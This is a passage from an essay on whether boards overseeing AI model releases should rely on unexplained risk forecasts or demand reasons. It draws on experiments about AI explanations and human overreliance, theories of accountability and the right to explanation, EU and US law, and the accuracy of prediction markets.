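Explanations written by language models are much easier to read than the output of those older tools. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a large field experiment on them with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a health competition, making 3,002 decisions to pass or reject. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Both kinds of AI help improved on unaided screening. Compared with the recommendation alone, the rationale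 made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but no more accurate, and there were signs that it led them to reject unconventional entries with high potential.

The 2026 version of the study found worse results for explanations. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that only recommendations without rationales improved the quality of decisions. Rationales suppressed what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person correctly rejects bad advice. The researchers say rationales did this by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that, overall, people agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with either kind of recommendation, against 54% for people who never saw one. The harm from rationales came mostly from evaluators rejecting more entries that a panel of four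 experts would have let through.

A laboratory experiment found much the same. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. None of the styles significantly changed the accuracy of people's own predictions. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

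Explanations can change which advice people reject without making them better at choosing what to reject. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes research by Maria De-Arteaga and others in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted features relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate.

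AI overseers may have the same weakness. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, judge another program's forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations didn't improve the judges' accuracy on any of five tasks. A control with empty explanations indicated that the presence of text raised the judges' confidence, whatever it said. When the program received unusual data it couldn't handle, the judges were less likely to flag its forecast as unreliable if it came with an explanation. Both judges are well behind current models, so newer ones might do better.

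### Explanations that people can check

Other experiments have found large benefits. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts how Ruth Cohen and colleagues tested the same kinds of help on two tasks. One task was a set of visual puzzles in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% alone to 49.8% with the answer, and was 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

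In a second experiment with the puzzles, which compared separate groups, people who read an explanation from a language model corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while people who saw only the AI's probability for its answer corrected 37.5%. This result favors the bare signal, but the evidence is weak. Each group had only twenty people, and the differences in error correction fell just short of statistical significance. Cohen and colleagues also later removed the word "persuasion" from their title and text.

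On the other task, logic questions from the American law school admission test, the result reversed. The AI was right 60% of the time. People who read its explanations scored 72.5%, against 48.5% for people who saw only its answer and 47.0% for people who saw its answer with a probability. People who read explanations adapted from ones written by human experts scored only 55.5%.

People who read the AI's explanations corrected 47.5% of its errors, and people who saw a probability corrected 35.0%. If "corrected" means that they answered correctly when the AI was wrong, the formula for a user's accuracy implies that the readers followed about 89% of the AI's right answers and the others only 55%. Roughly four-fifths of the readers' advantage in accuracy came from accepting good advice, and the rest from catching bad advice. These explanations therefore helped mainly by reducing excessive doubt,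 although critics of explanations tend to worry about excessive trust.

The reversal probably occurred because readers can check an explanation of a logic question against the question itself. If the AI's explanation is that an argument confuses correlation with causation, the reader can check the passage for that error. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the pattern, so people tend to take it on trust. Cohen and colleagues also changed the model and the style of explanation along with the task, so those changes could also explain the reversal.

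Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had proposed a theory of this kind in 2023, in which people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit, and many earlier explanations failed because they didn't make checking any easier. In their five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people over-relied on the AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives her example of an earlier experiment on reading comprehension, in which checking the AI's summary and explanation took as much work as reading the passage, and people just accepted the AI's answer.

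The screening experiment fits this pattern too. An early version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), separated criteria that evaluators could verify from those that called for judgment. Rationales made no significant difference on the verifiable criteria, but on matters of judgment, evaluators followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with rationales. When the AI recommended rejection on verifiable grounds, evaluators who clicked more were also more likely to override it, especially if they had a rationale to examine.

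Checkable explanations may also help people notice that a tool has got worse. In a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola, which Buijsman describes, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. People who saw only answers relied on it more. When its accuracy dropped partway through, they kept relying on it just as much, and performance fell most among those who had relied on it most.

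Taken together, the experiments support explanations that make an answer easier to check, but give little support to explanations in general. Someone can judge whether an explanation does this before running an experiment, which provides the test that Buijsman's argument lacked. The test also distinguishes checking the facts in an explanation from checking whether they support the answer. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, participants could verify from the table in front of them that a student studied five to ten hours a week, but not that this meant the student would pass.

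The board's forty pages are probably more like the student predictions than the logic questions. Directors can confirm that the safety team ran the tests it lists and that the model passed them. But rereading the document won't let them check the step that matters, which is whether passing those tests means the model is safe.

### Forecasts that officials don't use

A signal can also fail to improve outcomes because nobody uses it. Hanson suggests that managers avoid forecasts that would make them look bad later. A former British Treasury adviser, who now runs forecasting workshops for governments and AI companies, gives less cynical reasons. A minister's office is likely to send back a submission containing a raw percentage as too technical. Officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at, so they have no use for a precise answer to a question they never asked. They also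 hardly care whether one forecaster is slightly more accurate than another.

In this adviser's experience, numbers help most when two people in the same room discover that their forecasts are 40 percentage points apart. They then have to explain their reasoning, whereas words like "likely" would have hidden the disagreement. This is the testimony of one practitioner who sells the alternative, but it suggests that forecasts can draw out reasons even among people who would ignore the forecast itself.

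Some people prefer not to see the reasons behind a signal. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised female or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its advice. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate. A company that stands to profit from a release may likewise be content with a low risk score that comes with no reasons.

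Harford makes a different point, that people learn from making a forecast. He compares it to writing an essay. Someone who gets an AI to write one may end up with an excellent essay, but misses the thinking that goes into drafting and redrafting. Similarly, a good scenario exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to think about the future in a structured way, which can be valuable whatever they predict. Harford cites research by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, though this doesn't show that taking part improves decisions.

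The board could get some of this benefit by having each director write down a probability before seeing the pool's. If one writes 0.01% and another 5%, they have something to discuss. But the directors might then stick to their own estimates. The participants in the hotel review experiment also answered before they saw the advice, and they mostly kept their answers.

### Explaining the decision and leaving the tool opaque

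Buijsman thinks current methods can't properly explain the most advanced AI systems, so strictly requiring explanations would amount to a ban on them. He proposes that hospitals and governments could still use opaque tools, provided people can explain the final decision without referring to the tool's output. The tool can contribute at an earlier stage, as long as its output isn't more or less the decision itself.

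He gives three examples. The first is a system that helps doctors diagnose sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by suggesting possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. Doctors then explain their diagnosis by the results of ordinary tests. The second is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in which a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and a flag from either led to further tests. The third is a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score high enough. Employees assess the rest without AI help, so a person can explain every rejection.

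The sepsis system is probably the best example for the board to follow. Directors could ask the forecasters which test result would change their estimate the most, then have the safety team run that test. Suppose the forecasters think most of their 2% comes from the chance that the model would help someone attack a power grid. An outside evaluator could investigate that, and the board could base its decision on the findings. The forecasters would have to reveal some of their thinking, but one sentence might be enough.

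The insurer's scheme needs more care when applied to release decisions. It automates only the answer that claimants want, so nobody has a reason to appeal. But a company may want to release a model when the people at risk don't want it to. A board that cared mainly about those people could stop a release because of an unexplained risk estimate of 2%, but refuse to permit one on the basis of an unexplained estimate of 0.05%. The company would then sometimes hold back a harmless model without a stated reason.

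One weakness of the proposal is that someone still has to weigh the test results. If the directors do it by feel, they are using the clinical method, which did poorly in the research that followed Meehl. Buijsman's examples avoid the worst of this problem because specialists make the final decision using clear evidence, such as a biopsy. Directors deciding whether a new AI model is safe don't have evidence that clear.

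The other problem is that people can fluently explain a decision they didn't make. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a dataset and an AI agent to help them decide whether to recommend a policy. For each of four choices about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The analysts, who didn't know about the coin flips, chose the agent's option 86% of the time.

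More than half of the analysts considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't an error. But Buijsman requires that people be able to explain the decision without referring to the tool, and most of these analysts would have met that requirement by repeating arguments for an option the agent had been assigned at random.

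## The case that reasons are owed even when the signal is right

Buijsman counts only outcomes, so he would have no argument for explanations if directors could use an unexplained number perfectly. Other philosophers and lawyers think the board would still owe reasons, because they value accountability separately from accuracy. A minister can be accountable for a disastrous policy by answering every question about it in parliament. A board that releases ten harmless models without ever explaining why is unaccountable, even though its decisions were right.

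Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These can be as informal as bad publicity, but if none are possible, Bovens thinks the actor is only supplying information. He also thinks transparency is not enough, because publishing a document doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it.

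By this definition, a company that puts its forty-page safety case on its website isn't yet accountable for the release. Someone must also be able to question the directors about it, and the directors must face consequences if their answers are poor. If they have only the 2% figure, the directors can explain that they followed a pool with a good record, but they can't explain why the figure is 2% and not 0.05%.

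### Informed self-advocacy

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model to rate its teachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, thinks such people lack informed self-advocacy, by which she means the ability to have a say in the rules, to plan around them and to get mistakes corrected. Her argument that they have a right to an explanation runs roughly as follows:

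1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they can't avoid an institution that has power over their prospects.
2. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. The cost of providing explanations is tolerable for everyone concerned.

Vredenburgh supports the third step with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. She argues that most people with the same evidence wouldn't have known they had grounds to complain. To know that, they would have needed the employers' reasons for thinking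 the test was relevant to the job.

Vredenburgh thinks deciders owe people a high-level description of the rules, the main reasons for them, and free expert help in using both. She doesn't ask for an account of a machine's inner workings, and people can sometimes expose errors without one. An Australian system for finding overpaid welfare benefits spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so benefits they had properly claimed while out of work would look like overpayments. Once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without knowing how the software had handled their file.

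The most serious objection concerns decisions that nobody can reduce to rules in advance. Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, point out that an explanation helps people defend themselves only if it is true and can be independently checked. But they argue that these two requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decider has to discover which criteria matter. If a general duty to explain would systematically make decisions worse, people's interest in defending themselves can't justify it alone, though legality, fairness or trust may still require explanations in some cases.

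Release decisions are open-ended because nobody has a complete list of the ways a new model could do harm, and a good forecaster may be worried by a pattern they can't turn into a rule. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object more broadly in *No right to an explanation*. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right to one. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy.

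Vredenburgh's argument also applies less directly when the signal is right. If the 2% forecast is correct, it contains no mistake to fix, though people outside the boardroom can't know that. They would still have an interest in influencing the rules, and the board's most disputable rule is its 0.1% threshold. People who would bear the harm but get little of the benefit may reject how the board weighed the two, and they can argue about that without seeing the forecasters' reasoning.

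### Legitimate authority

Vredenburgh is mainly concerned with people subject to a decision. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that the powerful owe explanations primarily to the whole political community. He starts from the premise that power over people is always in tension with their freedom, equality and collective control of their shared life. Good results don't remove that tension, and he thinks people have reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. Whoever governs must also follow proper procedures and have the authorisation of the governed.

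Lazar then adds a publicity requirement, under which the people who authorise power must be able to tell whether those who hold it are meeting these conditions. People can tell only if the powerful can explain how they decide, so the powerful must be able to give that explanation, at least on demand.

The publicity requirement is the premise most open to doubt. Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer draw to appoint 100 litter constables and keeps no record of it. A constable who orders someone to pick up litter can't show any authority to do so, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any. But one could equally say that they have authority and can't prove it. A mayor who won a fair election is still the winner if a fire destroys the ballots. Lazar's claim about equality is harder to dismiss. He argues that social relations consist partly of how people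 understand them, so people who can't tell whether the powerful are treating them as equals aren't in a relationship of equals.

Lazar answers London's argument about treatments that work for unknown reasons by noting that medicine has three advantages: trials can verify a treatment, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same thing. The board has few of these advantages. Nobody can run a trial of a single release, and the company would collect the profits while outsiders bore much of the risk.

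*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* raises a different objection, that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. The paper adds that algorithms don't seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant sense. Even if that is right, a board of human directors still has those duties when it chooses to rely on an algorithm.

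Lazar allows an explanation to cover a whole system of decisions instead of each one, and requires only that it let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether the system is legitimate. If publication would be dangerous, elected representatives can receive the explanation in a secure setting. The board could therefore meet much of this requirement by disclosing its threshold and the reasons for it, who chose the forecasters, what information they saw and how accurate they had been. But Lazar also wants people to be able to check that a decision rests on appropriate considerations and that a trivial change in the inputs wouldn't have reversed it, and these disclosures wouldn't let them do that.

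Lazar's argument applies most clearly to a regulator, because he limits it to power used to govern, meaning to set, carry out and enforce an institution's norms. He thinks technology companies govern much of digital life, and that users' acceptance of the terms of service doesn't settle the matter, partly because some of the harms fall on other people. Yet putting people at risk isn't usually considered governing them. An attack on a power grid using a company's model would harm people who had never used the model, but a chemical plant also endangers its neighbours, and few would say that it governs them. To cover a company's own decision to release a model, Lazar would need a further argument that imposing a serious enough risk on the public creates the same duties as governing it.

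### Justifications and motives

Both arguments raise the question of whether a board must give the reasons that actually led to its decision. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think a good justification is enough, whatever produced the decision. They compare this with American appeals courts, which check a trial judge's stated reasons for legal errors and don't try to uncover the judge's true motives. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, similarly think administrative law is about the institution's justifying reasons rather than any official's private motives.

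On this view, the board could act on the 2% and then defend its decision with reasons of its own. Lazar would object that a justification shows only that the decision was acceptable, not how the board reached it or whether the board had the authority to make it. Courts sometimes consider motives, too. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence suggested officials had contrived that reason.

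Understanding a decision isn't enough to justify it. Babic and his co-authors imagine a simple, readable program that allocates donor organs fairly, except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars. Nobody should trust this program, even though everyone could follow its reasoning.

### The gatecrashers

Courts also reject some evidence that is both accurate and easy to follow. Suppose that 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only one of them bought a ticket. The organiser sues one spectator for the price of admission, and nobody has any other evidence about him. The probability that he didn't pay is 99.9%, and civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Yet it seems wrong to hold him liable on that figure, even though a court would accept the word of an eyewitness who is right 90% of the time. (The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced the puzzle in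 1977 with less lopsided numbers.)

Refusing to use the figure would lead to more mistakes. If the organiser sued all 1,000 people, a court that held everyone liable would make one mistake, compared with 999 if it held nobody liable.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), explained the difference in terms of causation. If an eyewitness reports that the spectator climbed the fence, his climbing probably caused her report. The ticket count has no such connection to what he did. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed another explanation in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). An eyewitness report is sensitive to the truth, because the witness probably wouldn't have accused the spectator if he had paid. The ticket count is almost completely insensitive, because it would have been nearly the same either way.

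Enoch and his co-authors don't think courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. They argue that insensitive evidence gives people no reason to obey the law. Let t be the price of a ticket and F the fine. If a gatecrasher has a probability d of being fined and a paying spectator has a probability e, paying is the cheaper choice only if

(d − e)F > t.

If a court fines everyone in the stands, no fine is large enough to make anyone buy a ticket, because people with tickets are as likely to be fined as people without them. Suppose instead that the court fines only those whom witnesses accuse, and that witnesses catch 60% of gatecrashers and wrongly accuse 5% of those who paid. Any fine above about 1.8 times the ticket price is then enough to make people buy a ticket.

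Not all of these explanations apply to oversight decisions, partly because stopping a release doesn't require blaming anyone. A 2% risk of serious harm can be a good reason to delay a release, even though a 2% probability of wrongdoing would be far too low to hold a company liable. Health authorities similarly quarantine travellers from a region with an outbreak, although most of them are healthy. The comparison with the spectator is closer if a regulator fines a company for recklessness because companies of its type are usually reckless.

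Thomson's test needs adjusting, because harm that hasn't happened yet can't cause a forecast. But one feature of a model can cause both a bad test result and later harm. If the forecasters based their 2% on tests of this model, the estimate has a causal connection to the model that an average over past releases lacks. It is less clear why that connection should matter morally. The spectator has a claim not to be blamed for what other spectators did, but a software product probably has no comparable claim against being withheld.

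The point about incentives applies best to AI oversight. Suppose the pool's estimate is 2% for every new model from every large company. A company then gets the same estimate however much it spends on safeguards, so the prospect of approval gives it no reason to spend. If good safeguards would lower the estimate to 0.05%, the company has a strong reason to build them.

This supports demanding responsive signals more than it supports demanding explained ones. A board could measure responsiveness without asking for reasons by showing one group of forecasters a description of the model with its safeguards and another group a description without them, then comparing the median forecasts. Reasons would still help the company, because it can't learn which safeguards to build from a number that responds to them. The puzzle also supports legible arguments less than it may seem to. Anyone can follow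 the inference from "999 in 1,000 didn't pay" to "he probably didn't pay", so the problem with that inference can't be that it is illegible.

### What the law requires

In the leading European case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances inadequate. As Dirutigliano and Baldini explain, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data.

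The court held that handing over a complex formula wouldn't satisfy this duty, but that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company says the information is a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

An explanation of what would have changed the result helps someone who wants a phone contract, but it doesn't let them question the rule. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, imagines a child protection agency whose algorithm tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as move house or enter treatment. Parents would have little choice but to comply without knowing why the change mattered, so the explanation would increase the state's power over them. Pamuk thinks governments should justify the whole system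 to the public by standards the public has set politically. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* adds that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a complex model's reasoning. They are therefore a poor basis for overturning an unfair decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions a person makes with help from an AI system. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

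American administrative law generally requires federal agencies to keep a record of the evidence and give reasons that a court can review. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision on car safety rules, courts have looked for a rational connection between the facts an agency found and the choice it made. If an agency blocked a model and cited only an unexplained figure of 2%, the company could sue and would have a good chance of winning. An agency that does nothing faces much less legal risk, because courts usually won't review a decision not to enforce a rule.

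Giving reasons in this way takes a lot of time and work. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites a recent change to the limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, and officials had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. Caputo argues that layers of procedure meant to keep government accountable have made it harder to understand. He also distinguishes knowing the reasons for a decision from knowing who is responsible for it. If named people have to decide whether to act on a bare signal, the public still knows who is responsible and lacks only the reasons.

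In the US, people can also get information by suing, although this is slow. The insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* recounts that managers told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the tool's predictions. After the company introduced the tool, its denial rate for such care more than doubled. Patients sued, and in March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce policies, training materials, staff performance records and documents about its internal AI review board. The court didn't order it to publish the source code.

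According to the lawsuit, patients who appealed a denial won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. So out of every 10,000 denials, patients would have appealed at most 20 and overturned about 18. These figures are weak evidence of the tool's accuracy, because the patients who appealed probably had unusually strong cases. The error rate could be anywhere from about 0.18%, if every other denial was correct, to about 90%, if the rest were as bad as the appealed ones. An insurer could estimate the rate by having doctors review a random sample of denials, which wouldn't require an explanation from the tool.

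None of these laws would entitle someone to an explanation if their only connection with a new model is that its release puts them at risk. The release is neither a decision about that person's data, which the EU's data protection law requires, nor a decision an organisation makes about them using a high-risk system, which Article 86 requires. American administrative law doesn't bind private companies, and the patients could sue UnitedHealth because it had insured them. California came closer with SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. However, the law leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, so the public can read the summaries but can't use the law to question the developers.

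### Accountability for process and for outcomes

Having to answer for a decision also affects how well people make it. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), reviewed the experiments and found that only some kinds of accountability made people think more carefully. Accountability worked best when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. The audience also had to care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason for asking, and be more interested in how people decided than in the result. People who already knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to say it, and those who had already committed themselves tended to defend what they had done.

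The board's safety team is in a bad position by these standards. It probably knows that the company wants to release the model, and it may reach its conclusion before it starts writing the safety case.

For a long time, this research seemed to favour judging people on how they reached a decision (process accountability) over judging them on results (outcome accountability). *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017) complicated that conclusion. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others. Those accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and their lead grew over time.

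Forecasters held accountable for their process, who had to show good thinking, shared knowledge more effectively, which made the people who read their explanations more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both process and outcomes were more accurate than those accountable only for process, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for outcomes. The combination looks useful for the board, which needs a good estimate and may also need to learn from the people who produced it. But the tournament's questions resolved within months, so forecasters accountable for outcomes could learn from their mistakes. A pool estimating the risk of a rare disaster would get very little of that feedback.

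### Scores as a form of accountability

Someone who favours signals without reasons can reply that published scores already hold forecasters to account, and more strictly than questioning does. A fluent expert can explain away a bad prediction, but the explanation won't change their Brier score, which measures how accurate their forecasts were. Tetlock has long promoted forecasting tournaments partly because pundits who are never scored can be wrong for decades without losing their audience.

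The reply has some force, because a pool of forecasters that loses its contract after a run of poor scores has been judged and has faced a consequence. Bovens's definition also requires the forecasters to explain themselves and answer questions, and an organiser could add that by making them write a review after each bad miss.

Scores do less to hold the board accountable. The forecasters estimated a risk, but the directors chose the threshold, decided whose estimate to use and approved or stopped the release. Whoever holds the board accountable would need to be able to question those choices. That could be a regulator, a legislature or an outside evaluator with access to the company, such as the nonprofit METR, whose review of Anthropic is discussed in a later section.

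Scores are also weakest as evidence after a disaster, when a forum would most want to know whether anyone was at fault. A forecaster who had put the chance of the disaster at 2% would get a Brier score of 0.960 for that question, and one who had put it at 0.05% would get 0.999. The scores differ by only 4%, although one estimate was forty times the other and only the lower one would have let the board release the model. A written record of what the forecasters assumed, and why the directors accepted it, would give the forum something to investigate.

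## How accurate markets, forecaster pools, ensembles and model confidence have been

The view that a board should follow the source with the better record is useful only if some sources have good records. Prediction markets and the best forecaster pools have good records on everyday questions, such as who will win an election or whether a central bank will cut interest rates. The best AI forecasters now roughly match the best human forecasters. Model confidence has a more mixed record, and a vote among models often provides much less evidence than one would expect from the number of models voting.

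### A million resolved questions

In October 2026, PNAS published a study of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. People trade for real money on Polymarket and Kalshi and for play money on Manifold, while on Metaculus they submit probabilities without trading. The questions covered twelve domains, and the forecasts looked hours to years ahead. The central result, quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok 2026), is that events the platforms gave a p% chance happened about p% of the time. An earlier version of the study, *The knowability of the future*, adds that this calibration appears early, when information is still scarce.

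The platforms' probabilities match outcomes less well in some subjects. The published abstract mentions systematic errors in "highly consequential areas", which Blizovsky (2026) lists in the Hebrew news report *A Tel Aviv University Study*. The probabilities were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. In *The Researcher Who Checked a Million Bets*, Weissberg (2026) interviewed Michael Gilead, who co-wrote the study, about how emotions skew forecasts on security.

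Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform gives each of 1,000 conflicts and 1,000 election results a 20% chance, and that 15% of the conflicts and 25% of the election results happen. The platform looks perfectly calibrated overall because 20% of all the events happened, but its forecasts were five percentage points too high for conflicts and five too low for elections. A board should therefore ask for a record on questions like its own. Even "technology" is a loose match, since that domain presumably includes many questions about product launches.

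Calibration is also only half of what a board needs, since a well-calibrated forecaster can still have no discrimination. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, therefore judges markets by the Brier score, which he splits into parts. Put the forecasts into groups by stated probability, so that nₖ forecasts out of N gave probability pₖ, and a share oₖ of those events happened. If ō is the share of all events that happened, then

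Brier score = Σnₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²/N − Σnₖ(oₖ − ō)²/N + ō(1 − ō).

The first term is the calibration error. The second lowers the score when a forecaster sorts events into groups that happen at different rates, and the third measures how uncertain the questions were. If 30% of events happen, someone who always says 30% scores 0.21. Someone who says 10% for half of the events and 50% for the other half, and is right about both frequencies, scores 0.17. Both have a calibration error of zero, so the difference comes from the second term.

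Markets do well on this fuller measure too. Decker found that they consistently beat the other forecasts he could compare them with, except sports gambling odds, which are themselves market prices. In Crosier (2026), *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, Kalshi's prices beat the most accurate public weather forecast in six of seven American cities, and their typical error across all seven was about 10% smaller. In the 2026 midterms, however, markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the race, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). They pulled ahead near Election Day, when the polls were out of date.

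Attracting more money to a prediction market may not improve its accuracy much, at least at first. People who win a bet on Polymarket tend to put some of the winnings into other markets they already trade in. Winning a fairly priced bet is mostly luck, so this money reaches the other markets more or less at random. Decker used these windfalls as a natural experiment and found that the extra money didn't change prices in the short run or, therefore, accuracy. He adds that traders may still do better research if they expect a market to be large.

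Very low prices need particular care. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) cites earlier work by Page and Clemen, who found that prices were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, especially when the outcome was a long way off. One likely cause is that betting against an unlikely event ties up money for a small return. A trader who thinks a 2-cent contract is too expensive has to stake 98 cents to win 2, a return of about 2%. If the contract runs for a year and a savings account pays 4%, the trader would earn more from the savings account even if the event is impossible, unless the exchange pays interest too. The price of an impossible event could therefore stay near 4 cents, so such a market cannot distinguish a 2% chance from the board's threshold of 0.1%.

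### Markets against pools

In *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities for 261 events in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The market's prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. In principle, markets should have this advantage because betting gives more influence to people who are confident enough to risk money. But the pool became more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then moved the combined probability further from 50%.

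There is a good reason for that last step. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two pieces are independent, someone who had both should multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or about 94%. Averaging the two forecasts gives only 80%, which would be right if both forecasters had found the same piece of evidence.

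The same goes for the board's 2%. The combined evidence may justify a much lower figure if each forecaster came down to 2% for a different reason, but not if they all relied on the same reassuring test. The median is the same in both cases, so the board would have to ask the forecasters what they relied on to tell which case it was in.

Superforecasters have also beaten Polymarket on interest rates. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared their forecasts for 25 meetings of four central banks, using a Brier score for three possible outcomes (raise, hold or cut). The superforecasters averaged 0.102 per meeting and Polymarket 0.126. The sample is small and covers a narrow subject, and Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, but he included every meeting and day for which both sources had forecasts.

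In Advisor Perspectives (2026), a mixture of 60% superforecasters and 40% Polymarket was more accurate than either alone. The weights seem to have been chosen to fit the same forecasts they were tested on, so the advantage would probably shrink on new questions. In the same data, superforecasters and Polymarket were both too cautious at the extremes, since events with forecasts below 20% almost never happened and those above 80% almost always did.

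### An intelligence market and written reports

All of these contests compare one number with another. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) is the closest anyone has come to directly testing a bare signal against written reasoning. It compared prices from a prediction market that the US intelligence community ran for its own staff with forecasts in the community's intelligence reports.

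The reports mostly expressed likelihood in words, so five analysts who hadn't worked on them translated them into probabilities. The analysts first made their own forecasts on the same questions. They then read the reports, estimated the probability that each one implied, and updated their own forecasts. The market was significantly more accurate than the probabilities the analysts inferred from the reports.

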